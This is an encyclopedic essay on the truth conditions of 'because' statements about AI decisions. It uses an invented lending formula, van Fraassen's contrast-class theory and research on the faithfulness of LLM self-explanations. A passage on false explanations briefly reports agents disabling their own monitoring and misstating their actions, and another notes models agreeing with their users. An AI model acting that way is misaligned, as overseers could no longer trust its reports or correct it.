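# Whether "because" statements about an AI's actions can be true or false

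## What a "because" statement about an AI's action claims

A "because" statement about an AI system's action names something the system did and offers a reason for it, as in "the program turned down the loan because the applicant had missed payments" or "I recommended the earlier train because the later one often runs late". Sometimes a person makes the statement on the system's behalf, as when a bank writes to a customer whose application its software has rejected, and sometimes the system produces it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a reason for almost any answer if a user asks for one. The reason after "because" is called a stated reason, and a stated reason that a model produces about its own output is called a self-explanation.

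Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether somebody could check a "because" statement about an AI's actions and find it true or false. In Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation, the truth of a "because" statement depends on the question it answers. Some sceptics doubt that there is any fact for the statement to report, since a network spreads what it has learned across millions of numbers. Both positions depend on what the statement claims, and "it did X because Y" can mean several different things.

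### A lender with a written rule

The following example is constructed: the lender and both applicants are invented. The lender computes a score from three facts about each applicant.

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments + years in job

It approves anyone who scores 6 or more and refuses everyone else.

| Applicant | Income (tens of thousands) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
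|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | refuse |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 | approve |

Ana asks why she was refused, and the lender gives a stated reason: "Ana was refused because she missed two payments." If she had missed no payments and everything else were the same, her score would be 9, well above the cutoff. So the reason answers the question "Why was Ana refused rather than approved?" Her income answers it too, since with Ben's income she would have scored 7 and been approved. But Ben also missed two payments, and the lender approved him. If Ana is asking why she was refused when Ben wasn't, the missed payments don't answer her question, because the two applicants differ only in income.

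All of this is easy because someone wrote the rule down. Anyone who doubts the lender can find the term for missed payments, read its weight and redo the sum. A learned system has no such list of terms. Language models are neural networks, which learn their abilities from data without a programmer spelling out the rules (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Training adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between simple units, a little at a time over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well.

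Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a similar lending case. Lucie applies for a mortgage, a network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank declines. She wants to know what counted against her. It might have been her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the list of about 100,000 numbers that went into the network, and it can show her the weights on about 150,000 connections. But it can't tell her how the network assessed any of these facts. The bank could change her income and run the network again, but the result would be harder to interpret than it is for Ana, because in a network the effect of one entry can depend on all the others. In Ana's case, each missed payment lowers the score by three points whatever the other entries are.

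### What kind of reason Y is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason for action. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anyone to act. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the action happened, even if it doesn't count in favour of the action and the agent never thought of it.

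One fact can fill more than one of these roles. In the encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours introducing it, and may also be what motivated her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be why she introduced it.

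Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to tell apart. The standard example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her infidelity, a supposed fact about Desdemona. Her infidelity can't explain the killing, because she was faithful. The explanatory reason is that he believed she was unfaithful, which is a fact about his mind.

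As a normative claim, "because she missed two payments" means that missed payments count in favour of refusing a loan, presumably because people who have missed payments are more likely to miss more. That could be true even if the lender's formula had no term for payments. As an explanatory claim, it means that the missed payments brought about the refusal, which is true because they took six points off Ana's score and left her below the line. As a motivating claim, it means that the formula took her missed payments to be a reason against lending to her. There is no reason to believe that, since a sum with three terms doesn't take anything to be a reason. The people who chose the weight of −3 may well have had risky borrowers in mind, but that was their reason for writing the rule.

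It matters which of these a person is asking for, and people often confuse them. Cappelen and Dever hold that Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason for the rejection, which sounds normative. In their closing pages, they leave open whether explanations of AI decisions should follow the model of motivating or of explanatory reasons in humans, or whether AI calls for a new theory. Yet Lucie's question about French film is hardly a request for justification, since she suspects that there is none. Even if the bank made an excellent case for refusing her, she would still not know whether her Twitter habits had led to the rejection.

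### Whether a machine can have motivating reasons

For a formula, the motivating reading fails quickly. Robots and language models are less clear. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, begins with what hardly anyone would dispute, namely that there are reasons *why* robots behave as they do. The way engineers programmed a robot is a structuring cause of its behaviour, and an event in its surroundings is a triggering cause. Either can be the right thing to cite, depending on what the asker is interested in. (For Ana's refusal, the formula is the structuring cause and the arrival of her application is the trigger.)

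A reason *for which* an agent acts is a consideration the agent takes to favour the action. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but they did not treat it as a reason to stay away. If they oversleep constantly and go to the doctor about it, they are acting on the fact that they oversleep. Sandis asks whether robots can ever act for reasons in this sense. He thinks the answer matters because machines that make important decisions for people ought to make them for reasons.

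That depends on whether the machine can believe anything. Millière and Buckner describe a spectrum of opinion on whether language models have beliefs and desires. It runs from the view that attributing beliefs to them is a category error to the view that, if belief best explains a model's coherent, goal-directed conversation, that is enough to justify the attribution. Models' answers can change when a user rewords the prompt, which is evidence against settled beliefs. Attributing desires is difficult for a separate reason. Most agents built on language models (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) get their goals from their designers and do not form an integrated set of their own.

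*Against Coercion* (2026) takes a more favourable view, using a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent meets this standard if there is at least one alternative situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on that reason. The paper argues that current language models arguably meet it already, because no exact algorithm could handle demanding conversations unless the model could track what its users want. It also suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could respond to its own.

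That last step is a question, and it leaves open that a system might track other people's wants very well while having none of its own. The standard also depends heavily on the word "recognise". Ana's lender would have acted differently if she had missed no payments, so a line of arithmetic already satisfies the part of the definition about alternative situations. The difference between a reasoner and a formula must therefore lie in the recognising, and it is not obvious that behaviour alone could show whether a language model does that.

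Someone who thinks that models recognise no reasons should reject "I refused her because she missed two payments" as a report of a motivating reason, but they can still accept it as an explanation of the refusal. Some of the disagreement over whether AI systems "really" have reasons probably arises because people interpret the same sentence as making different claims.

### How the statement can be false

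On the usual view of explanation, both sides of a "because" statement must be true. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Maria Alvarez, says that a true explanation needs a true explanandum (the thing to explain) and a true explanans (the thing that explains it). The explanans must also actually explain the explanandum. So "it did X because Y" is not true if the AI didn't do X, if Y is false, or if Y doesn't explain why the AI did X.

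X may not have happened. Perhaps a clerk misread the screen and the lender approved Ana after all. This sort of mistake is trivial with loans, but less so with agents that work through long tasks and then describe what they did. Logs can establish what a system did without establishing why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had misstated its own actions to a user, and the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" of why the agent had acted as it did.

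A "because" statement can also be false because Y is false. Suppose Ana never missed a payment, but a typing error put two missed payments on her record. Then "because she missed two payments" is false, even though the formula worked as its designers intended. She was refused because her record lists two missed payments. We can correct the explanation by citing her record instead of the supposed fact, just as we would cite Othello's belief.

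Philosophers disagree more about whether a false Y also makes a claim about *motivating* reasons false. Many say that Othello's reason for acting was a falsehood he believed. Peter Unger found such claims inconsistent, as in "his reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't". Jonathan Dancy once went further than most and held that even an explanation could be true when what it cited was false, so "I took my umbrella because it was raining" might be true on a dry day, but he had abandoned that position by 2014. So if AI systems have motivating reasons, a claim about those reasons might be true even when Y is false, but the explanation would still fail.

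The last possibility is that X and Y both hold but Y does not explain X. An example is "the lender refused Ana because she applied on a Tuesday", when she did apply on a Tuesday but the formula has no term for the day of the week. A subtler case is "because she has been in her job for one year and not two". Years in the job do count, but a second year would only have brought her to 4, and the lender would still have refused her. This failure is the hardest to catch because X and Y both match the records. An auditor can read a written rule and see that it doesn't include the day of the week, but a learned network has no list of factors to check.

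People seem to make this sort of mistake about themselves. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, people choosing among identical items tended to pick the one on the right and, when asked why, said it was of better quality. A common conclusion is that position was the real reason and that people confabulated, meaning they made up an explanation in good faith. Sandis argues against this in a paper on verbal reports, on the grounds that a reason why someone took a consideration to favour an option is not thereby a reason for which they chose it. Finding the background cause therefore does not reveal a "real" reason that competes with the one the person gave. The rightward bias may explain why the item looked better, and the person may still have chosen it because it looked better.

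This defence seems right about motivating reasons, but it has two limits. The items were identical, so "because it was better" still fails as an explanation. The defence also applies to a language model only if the model had some consideration in view when it chose. If it composed the reason afterwards, at the user's request, there was no earlier consideration for the bias to explain.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

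Computer scientists who study self-explanations mostly use another pair of terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits the distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who drew it in 2020. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju applied it to language models in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024). They judged the models good at giving plausible explanations but said little was known about how faithful those explanations were. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* puts the question of faithfulness plainly, as whether explanations convey "the factors actually responsible for the decision". In the philosophers' terms, that is a question about explanatory reasons.

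Suppose the lender had told Ana it refused her because her savings were too low. Ana would probably believe this, since it sounds like something a lender would say. But the formula has no term for savings, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. She might then save for years without changing her score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. It also separates faithfulness from the quality of the decision, since a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how it got there. If Ana would in fact have repaid the loan, refusing her was a mistake, but her missed payments were still the reason she was refused.

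Herrewijnen and colleagues rate self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. The explanations are plausible partly because training favours coherent and helpful text, and partly because models tend to agree with the people they talk to. The researchers question their faithfulness because a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, which makes a stated reason harder to check.

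The measurements are more mixed than this suggests. *Mind the Gap* tested models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on three classification tasks. It found that their self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment, but that a gap remained between perceived and actual reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's self-explanations helped other models predict what it would do. They helped for every model in the study, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed small edits to a text that should change their own verdict on it. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size, and the larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the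 reasons that people gave.

So plausibility and faithfulness can rise together as models grow. That is encouraging, but it holds on average, and a customer like Ana has only one decision and one stated reason to go on. Correcting a third of the wrong predictions also leaves two thirds of them wrong. Even a perfect score for faithfulness would not settle every dispute about a "because". The lender's reply to Ana is completely faithful to its formula, but it is still the wrong answer if she wanted to know why Ben got the loan and she didn't.

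## The view that its truth depends on the question asked

The lender described its formula correctly but didn't answer Ana's question, because she was asking about Ben. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation around mismatches like this. He thinks it was a mistake to treat explanation as a relation between just a theory and a fact, and he adds a third term, the context in which somebody asks. In his theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the context determines which question the words express.

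One of van Fraassen's examples, taken from Norwood Russell Hanson, is a road death. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thinks that in a certain sense nobody can combine these into one big explanation, because each expert holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and points out that with a clear view there need not have been an accident, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes.

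### The three parts of a why-question

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be three different questions, depending on which word the speaker stresses. A speaker who stresses "Adam" is asking why he ate it and not somebody else. One who stresses "apple" is asking why he chose that fruit over the others in the garden, and one who stresses "eat" is asking why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a decent answer to why he ate the apple instead of handing it back, but a bad answer to why he chose it over a pear, which would have filled him just as well.

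Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question with an ordered triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact that the question asks about. X is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and its alternatives. Each alternative, such as Adam's eating a pear, is a foil. R is the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the asker wants. Askers rarely spell out X or R. Van Fraassen assumes that the people in a conversation can normally tell what the alternatives are, an assumption psychologists can test.

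What counts as an answer depends on R as much as on the contrast class. Suppose an electrical conductor has warped during a short circuit. Someone who asks why may want to know what events led up to it, such as a person closing the wrong switch. If everyone already knows those, the question is more likely about a standing condition, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. It could also be about what function the warping serves in the power station. In a modernised version of an example from Aristotle, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it is a good answer if they are rewiring the house and he is afraid he has caused a short. A bank that answered Ana with a printout of its model's weights would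 be much like the son when his father is asking about company.

Relevance also depends on the contrast class. In the same conversation, someone might want to know what events led Adam to take the apple rather than the pear (Eve offered him an apple) and what motives he had for eating it rather than refusing. So the relevance relation R is between a proposition A, the reason offered, and the pair ⟨P, X⟩.

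### What the speaker asserts

Written out in full, an answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives such an answer appears to claim four things:

- P is true.
- The other members of X are false.
- A is true.
- A is relevant, meaning that it bears R to ⟨P, X⟩.

This list leaves out causes, laws of nature and what would have happened otherwise. Many philosophers expect "because" to bring in something of the kind, but van Fraassen denies it and gives an example to show how little the word adds. If you ask him why he got up at seven, and he thinks you want the events that led to his getting up, he says "because I was woken up by the clatter the milkman made". If he thinks you want a motive, he says that he had no reason really, that the milkman woke him and he got up from force of habit. The facts about the milkman are the same in both replies, but he leaves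 "because" out of the second since he doesn't think the clatter is the kind of thing you want.

He then proposes, as a matter of bookkeeping, to count something as a direct answer only if A is relevant. The speaker then no longer needs to assert that A is relevant, and "because" only signals that an answer is coming. A direct answer is a proposition that is true exactly when P and A are true and every member of X other than P is false, where A is some proposition that bears R to ⟨P, X⟩.

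Ana originally asked why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Context fixes which triple her question expresses, and so what counts as an answer. "Because she missed two payments" is then true if and only if the lender refused her, it did not approve her, and she missed two payments. Anyone with her file could quickly check this. The answer is true or false in the same way as any description. This suits van Fraassen, an empiricist who holds that explanations contain no special kind of information that descriptions lack.

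A drawback of this theory is that it can make an apparently false statement true. "The lender refused Ana because she applied on a Tuesday" looked clearly false, since the formula has no term for the day of the week. On this theory, its truth depends on R. The statement doesn't answer a question that asks for a factor the formula scores, but it is true if the question asks for any event that led up to the refusal, since her applying on a Tuesday was one. In that case, whatever is wrong with the statement must be something other than falsehood.

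### When the question does not arise

A why-question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. Van Fraassen derives three presuppositions from the definition above: that the topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one proposition bearing the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class is true. If any of these fails, the proper response is to correct the asker. For example, if a clerk misread the screen and the lender approved Ana, no "because" statement can correctly answer why the lender rejected her.

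Whether a question arises is a separate matter, which depends on K, the theories and information that the people in the conversation share. The question arises if K implies that the topic is the only true member of the contrast class, and K does not imply that any presupposition is false. Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) gives the example of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who disappeared in 1975. "Why was Hoffa murdered?" did not arise for Salmon, who knew only that Hoffa had vanished. A question can also fail to arise because K implies that it has no answer. An example is why an unstable nucleus decayed at one moment and not another, since there is no reason according to the best physics. If K leaves open which of the possible answers is true, the question still arises, but nobody present can answer it.

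The contrast class alone can determine whether a "because" statement answers a question. Paresis is a disease that strikes a small share of people with untreated syphilis. When a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis and his brothers don't, "because he had untreated syphilis" answers her. If she asks why he has it and the other members of his country club don't, when all of them have had untreated syphilis, the question has no answer.

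The requirement that every foil be false has drawn some criticism. Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, a master's thesis in logic, points out that people ask why burning methane produced carbon dioxide when it also produced water vapour, and why John went to a party that plenty of others attended. Shaheen keeps the requirement by taking the contrast class from an earlier question in the conversation, one that the topic answered. If that question was "What did the lender do with Ana's application?", the possible answers exclude one another, and it doesn't matter that the lender refused dozens of other people on the same day. I think this is a sensible repair, though it makes the contrast class depend even more on the history of the conversation.

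The same account determines which questions about motives arise. Everyone accepts that a formula that adds three terms has no motives, so the question "What did the formula have against Ana?" does not arise. People disagree about whether a language model ever acts on a consideration, so the same question about a model can arise for one user but not for another.

### Grading an answer that is true

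Van Fraassen separates how good an answer is from whether it is true, and he admits to having "rather less confidence" in this part of the theory. He evaluates an answer first by how probable A is in the light of K, and rejects it if K implies that A is false. He then considers how much A favours the topic over the foils, and finally how the answer compares with other possible answers.

Favouring is awkward to define because the asker already knows how things turned out. Given everything Ana knows, the probability that the lender refused her is 1, and no answer can raise it. The grader therefore uses only part of K, written K(Q), which consists of the general theory of the matter and some known facts that don't imply the outcome. If K(Q) and A together imply that the topic is true and the foils are false, A gets the highest marks. Otherwise the grader looks at how A shifts the probabilities.

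His illustration has a thousand possible outcomes, the first of which is the topic. Before the answer, the first ten outcomes have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 have about 0.00001 each. After it, the topic has a probability of 0.090, and every other outcome has about 0.001. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it was tied with nine other outcomes and is now nearly a hundred times as likely as any other. So an answer can be good even if it lowers the probability of what it explains.

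He says that the topic's lowest odds against any foil should rise, and that the number of foils at those odds should fall. In his example, the lowest odds rise from 1:1 to about 99:1, but the number of foils at the lowest odds also rises, from nine to 999. He declines to give a formula for weighing one change against the other, so the example is less clear-cut than it looks.

An answer can also be worse because a better one makes it irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men, which made "Janet is a woman" look like a reason she didn't get in. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to the departments that admitted fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her probability of admission. P screens off A from B if the probability of B given both P and A is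 the same as its probability given P alone. For any earlier state we might cite in a deterministic process, some other equally good answer screens it off. Van Fraassen therefore concludes only that an answer is better in some respect if it screens off another answer that doesn't screen it off in turn.

### Why Ana and not Ben

In the question that the lender got wrong, the topic is that the lender refused Ana, and the foil is that it refused Ben. The topic is true and the foil is false, so the question arises. Ana did miss two payments, so whether the answer "because she missed two payments" is true depends on whether those missed payments are relevant.

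Van Fraassen allows the relevance relation to be very demanding, and one of his examples of a demanding request is "give me a motive strong enough to account for murder". Suppose Ana's request is for a scored factor on which she did worse than Ben. Two missed payments don't qualify, since Ben missed two as well. Anyone who offers them claims that they are relevant when they aren't, and so says something false. (That is the verdict if relevance is part of what the speaker asserts. After his further step, the reply isn't a false answer, because it isn't an answer to this question at all.)

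He thinks people usually ask for less than that. Suppose Ana is asking only for some factor that the formula scores. Missed payments are one, so the reply is relevant and true, and its fault is in the grading.

To illustrate the fault with numbers, suppose the asker knows the formula and knows that both applicants missed two payments and have been in their jobs for one year. The asker doesn't know their incomes, and thinks each is equally likely to be 30,000, 40,000 and so on up to 80,000. The formula refuses applicants with this history who earn 50,000 or less, so each of the two starts with a one in two chance of refusal.

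| Answer | Probability that the lender refused Ana | Probability that it refused Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ana missed two payments | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ana earns 40,000 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ana earns 40,000 and Ben earns 60,000 | 1 | 0 |

The missed payments have no effect, and the two incomes get top marks. This is the result one would hope for, but it depends on what the grader puts into K(Q). Suppose the grader includes both incomes and Ben's whole record, and leaves out only Ana's missed payments. With her income and one year in the job, she would pass with one missed payment and fail with two. "She missed two payments" now implies that the lender refused her and not Ben, so the poor answer gets top marks. Van Fraassen acknowledges that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose K(Q). The choice seems easy in Ana's case, since she brought up Ben because of his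 missed payments, but it would not be easy with the 100,000 numbers that go into a network like SmartCredit.

Whether an answer is false or only poor also matters in practice. On the weak reading, the lender can truthfully say that it told Ana nothing false, even though she has learned nothing about Ben.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen also wanted the relevance relation to solve an old puzzle. Carl Hempel had held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws of nature and particular circumstances. If a tower has height h and the sun stands at an angle α, its shadow has length l = h / tan α. That derivation seems to explain the shadow. But we can equally well derive the height from the shadow, using h = l × tan α, and hardly anyone thinks that the shadow's length explains the tower's height.

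The lender's formula has the same feature. Anyone can work out from Ana's score of 3, her income and her one year in the job that she missed two payments, but the score isn't why she missed them.

He replies with a short story that reverses the direction of explanation. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year, and so made it 175 feet high. The tower's height and the sun's position explain the shadow. That night a maid tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In her version, the tower is that high because its shadow had to reach the terrace.

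Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, is not persuaded. In the maid's version, the builder's plan explains the height, together with the plan's success and the stability of the building. The length of the shadow matters only as information about what he planned. The original puzzle was about the shadow, the sun and the laws of optics, and nobody has yet produced a context in which these explain the height by themselves. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen against the objections of Kitcher and Salmon but concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the problem as Hempel's account raised it. Kitcher seems to be right here. If a software tester invented an applicant with two missed payments in order to get a score of 3, the tester's intention would explain the entry in the record, but the score and the arithmetic would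 still not explain it by themselves.

### Whether anything can explain anything

Kitcher traces the trouble to R, on which the formal theory places no limits. He shows that this lets any truth explain any other. For example, A is the true proposition that Paris is the capital of France, and B is the true proposition that the lender refused Ana. The question's topic is B, and its contrast class contains only B and its denial. R is defined to hold only between A and this topic and contrast class. Everyone in the conversation accepts B, and nothing they accept rules out a true answer, so the question arises. Its only direct answer is "because Paris is the capital of France", and that answer is true.

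An earlier paper, *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (Kitcher and Salmon 1987), gives a less artificial example. The question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then answer the question, with astrology linking them to the date. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. Without limits on R, anything could count as explaining anything. If he adds limits that prevent this, he has to admit that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable phenomena, which he denies.

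Van Fraassen's defenders answer that he did impose a limit. Before he introduces the triple, he writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context chooses only among the factors that pass this test. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, think this settles the Kennedy case. They argue that van Fraassen would reject the question because accepted science has no place for astral influence, so it is a mistake to criticise how he would grade answers to it. Alan Richardson (1995) makes the same argument in *Explanation*. Cani quotes him as saying that requiring relevant factors to come from the shared theories "disallows Kitcher and Salmon's silly relations".

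The text supports the defenders less than they suggest. Van Fraassen mentions the limit only in passing and does not include it in his definition of a direct answer. Sixteen pages later, discussing the warped conductor, he says that a request for the events leading up to the warping allows even witches' spells as answers, since the evaluation of answers comes later. That is hard to reconcile with a test that excludes the stars from the start. The theory probably needs the limit, and those who want to keep it should write it into the definition of R.

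The other half of the dilemma concerns what makes the limit objective. Lloyd and Anderson point out that Kitcher and Salmon reject the stars as an explanation by appealing to twentieth-century science. Nobody has any other way to find out which relations are real, so a believer in objective relevance and a follower of van Fraassen will accept and reject the same questions. This reply is good as an account of how people practise explanation but less good as an account of truth, because it allows a community with a mistaken theory to give "because" answers that are true in its own context. Shaheen accepts something close to this. He treats a conversation between astrologers as no less coherent than one between scientists, and leaves open, as a question for metaphysics, whether some further, objective standard applies. Other philosophers, including John Carroll, deny that context affects the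 truth of a "because" statement at all.

### What would restrict relevance for an AI's reasons

The written formula used by Ana's lender determines which questions about her score to reject, as accepted science does in the Kennedy case. The formula has three terms, and the day of the week is not one of them, so a question about how the day affected her score should be rejected, like the question about the stars.

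SmartCredit has no such list. A case in Lloyd and Anderson suggests what to say when the accepted theory gives no answer. One person in a group has developed lung cancer, and Bill asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history. Jane, who holds a biomedical theory on which smoking matters, answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking is irrelevant. If his only ground is that his tarot reader told him so, he isn't entitled to reject Bill's question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. He could reject it only if he had good grounds for a scientific theory that excludes smoking.

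Lucie's suspicion about French film puts her bank in Dick's position. The accounts she follows were among the network's inputs, and no accepted theory rules them out as the reason. An employee who tells her they can't have been the reason, without having tested it, has no more right to say so than Dick has. The bank can honestly say only that it doesn't know, and giving her all 150,000 weights would not change that. Van Fraassen holds that even an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no explanations, only the information needed to answer any question someone asked.

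A restriction to science may not suit every question people ask about AI systems. Salmon observes that some why-questions are requests for moral justification. A court that asks why a medical school admitted a minority applicant over someone with somewhat better qualifications is asking for the ethical basis of the decision. If Lucie is asking what entitled the bank to refuse her, the relevant considerations are norms of fair lending, which no one will find by studying networks.

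The hardest case is a language model that gives its own reason, such as "I recommended the earlier train because the later one often runs late." If R includes any consideration that favours the earlier train, the statement is true if the model recommended that train over the later one and the later one often runs late. It would be true even if the model had composed the reason afterwards and the delays had played no part in the recommendation. Researchers who study faithfulness would not accept that, and they can ask for a stricter R that admits only considerations that led to the output. But whether the delays led to the output is the fact about the model that is in dispute. Van Fraassen's further step moves that fact from what the speaker asserts to the test for whether the speaker has answered the question, but somebody still has to find out whether the reason passes that test.

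## The view that context changes how useful an answer is but not whether it is true

The son said nothing false when he told his father that the porch light was on because the switch was closed, but the answer was no use to his father. Some philosophers would say the same of every such case. They hold that a "because" sentence has the same truth value whoever asks, and that context affects only which of the many true answers is worth giving.

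Carroll (2020), in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, splits the opposing view into two theses. According to the Relevance Thesis, the truth of an explanation depends on which factors the context counts as relevant. According to the Contrastivity Thesis, it depends on a contrast that the context supplies, such as "rather than the pear". Carroll calls the combination "enticing" but rejects both theses. Van Fraassen, James Woodward and Jonathan Schaffer have defended parts of the view. Several philosophers accept the Contrastivity Thesis but reject the Relevance Thesis.

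### True but not worth saying

If lightning started a forest fire, a ranger who explained the fire by citing the oxygen in the air would sound odd, even though fires need oxygen. David Lewis and J. L. Mackie thought the oxygen is still a cause, just as the lightning is. Lewis explained the oddness using Paul Grice's account of how a remark can be true and still be a bad contribution to a conversation, because it is irrelevant, already known to everyone, or suggests something false.

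The statement "The lender refused Ana because it had set its cutoff at 6" is true, since she would have passed with a cutoff of 3. Ana can't do anything with that answer, but a regulator looking into whether the lender is too strict might want it.

This view needs few extra assumptions, since everyone needs something like Grice's rules anyway. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, argues that it doesn't fit how people hear these sentences. Kierkegaard's madman keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", and nobody thinks he has said anything false, only something irrelevant. A railway switch with three settings gives a different result. One setting derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it quickly. If somebody sets the switch to local, "Setting it to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive" sounds false, not just irrelevant, because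 they would have arrived either way.

People also deny such claims outright, as when a ranger says that the lightning caused the fire and the oxygen didn't. On Lewis's view, this denial is false as well as irrelevant, so a rule against irrelevant statements can't explain why anyone would make it. The original claim also sounds no better with a disclaimer, as in "The oxygen caused the fire, but I don't mean that the lightning played no role."

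Schaffer doesn't claim that these arguments are decisive, and they seem weaker for "because" than for "caused". People often use "caused" to pick out the main cause. "The fire started because lightning struck and because there was oxygen" is pedantic, but few people would deny that it started because there was oxygen. The railway example carries over to "because", but it states its contrast in the words "rather than express". It therefore shows that different sentences differ in truth, which Carroll could accept, but not that context changes the truth of a single sentence.

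### Keeping the contrast and dropping relevance

Nickel (2010), in *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, grants that "Adam ate the apple because he was hungry" can be true or false depending on the contrast, but objects to the claim that context also selects a relevance relation once the contrast is fixed.

He tests this on van Fraassen's example of a warped conductor, but puts the conductor in a space probe. It would not have warped without both a surge of current and the Earth's magnetic field, but on van Fraassen's theory an answer that cites the surge and one that cites the field could satisfy different relevance relations.

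Nickel then combines the answers. Someone who says that the conductor warped because of the current and because of the field is plainly right. If the truth of each half depended on its own relevance relation, the context would have to change mid-sentence. Contexts can do this. For example, if a man who is short for a basketball player calls himself tall and adds that he towers over the children at a day-care centre, his listeners will adjust their standard to make what he said true, which Lewis called accommodation.

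But listeners can normally refuse to accommodate. If someone says that Adam ate the apple because Eve offered it to him, a listener can object that this isn't true, since Adam might have juggled it instead. Nobody can object to the conductor sentence in the same way, because it would be a mistake to reply, "No it didn't, it only warped because of the current." Nickel concludes that nothing shifted and that both halves were true all along.

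Nickel considers a possible counterexample. At a department meeting, someone says "Everybody is here" when only the philosophers have arrived, and a colleague replies that the linguists aren't. The first speaker can't now insist that everybody is here, so the shift in context seems impossible to resist. He answers that the context does shift, but not in order to make the colleague's remark true, so it isn't accommodation.

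The porch light example also passes Nickel's test. The light is on because the switch is closed and because the family is expecting company. The father can't deny the first explanation just because he wanted the second.

Nickel then argues that a single relevance relation covers every subject. A calculator shows 4 after someone enters "2+2=" because of how it is wired, and also because 2+2=4. He takes both explanations to be true and to address the same contrast, between 4 and other numbers. Arithmetic doesn't cause anything, so he infers that explanation can't always mean giving causes.

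This step is less convincing. Suppose the calculator has a fault and shows 4 for every input. It is still true that 2+2=4, but that is no longer why the calculator shows 4. The arithmetic seems to explain the display only if the wiring is sensitive to it. The same would apply to a language model that outputs "I answered 4 because 2+2=4".

### Woodward's middle position

Woodward, a philosopher of science, explains outcomes by what would happen if somebody intervened to change a factor. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), he holds that context only fixes the contrast class, and that once it is fixed, nothing about the conversation affects even how *good* an explanation is.

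The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, by Woodward and Lauren Ross, explains why this concession to context is harmless. One person may ask why a conductor is bent when it used to be straight, and another why it is bent when a different conductor is straight. Their interests determine which question they ask, but each question simply picks out a different thing to explain. A traditional theory of explanation would be in trouble only if the asker's interests still made a difference after somebody had fully specified what needs explaining. The entry's notes add that an explanation may seem to depend on context only because someone has left a relevant feature unstated.

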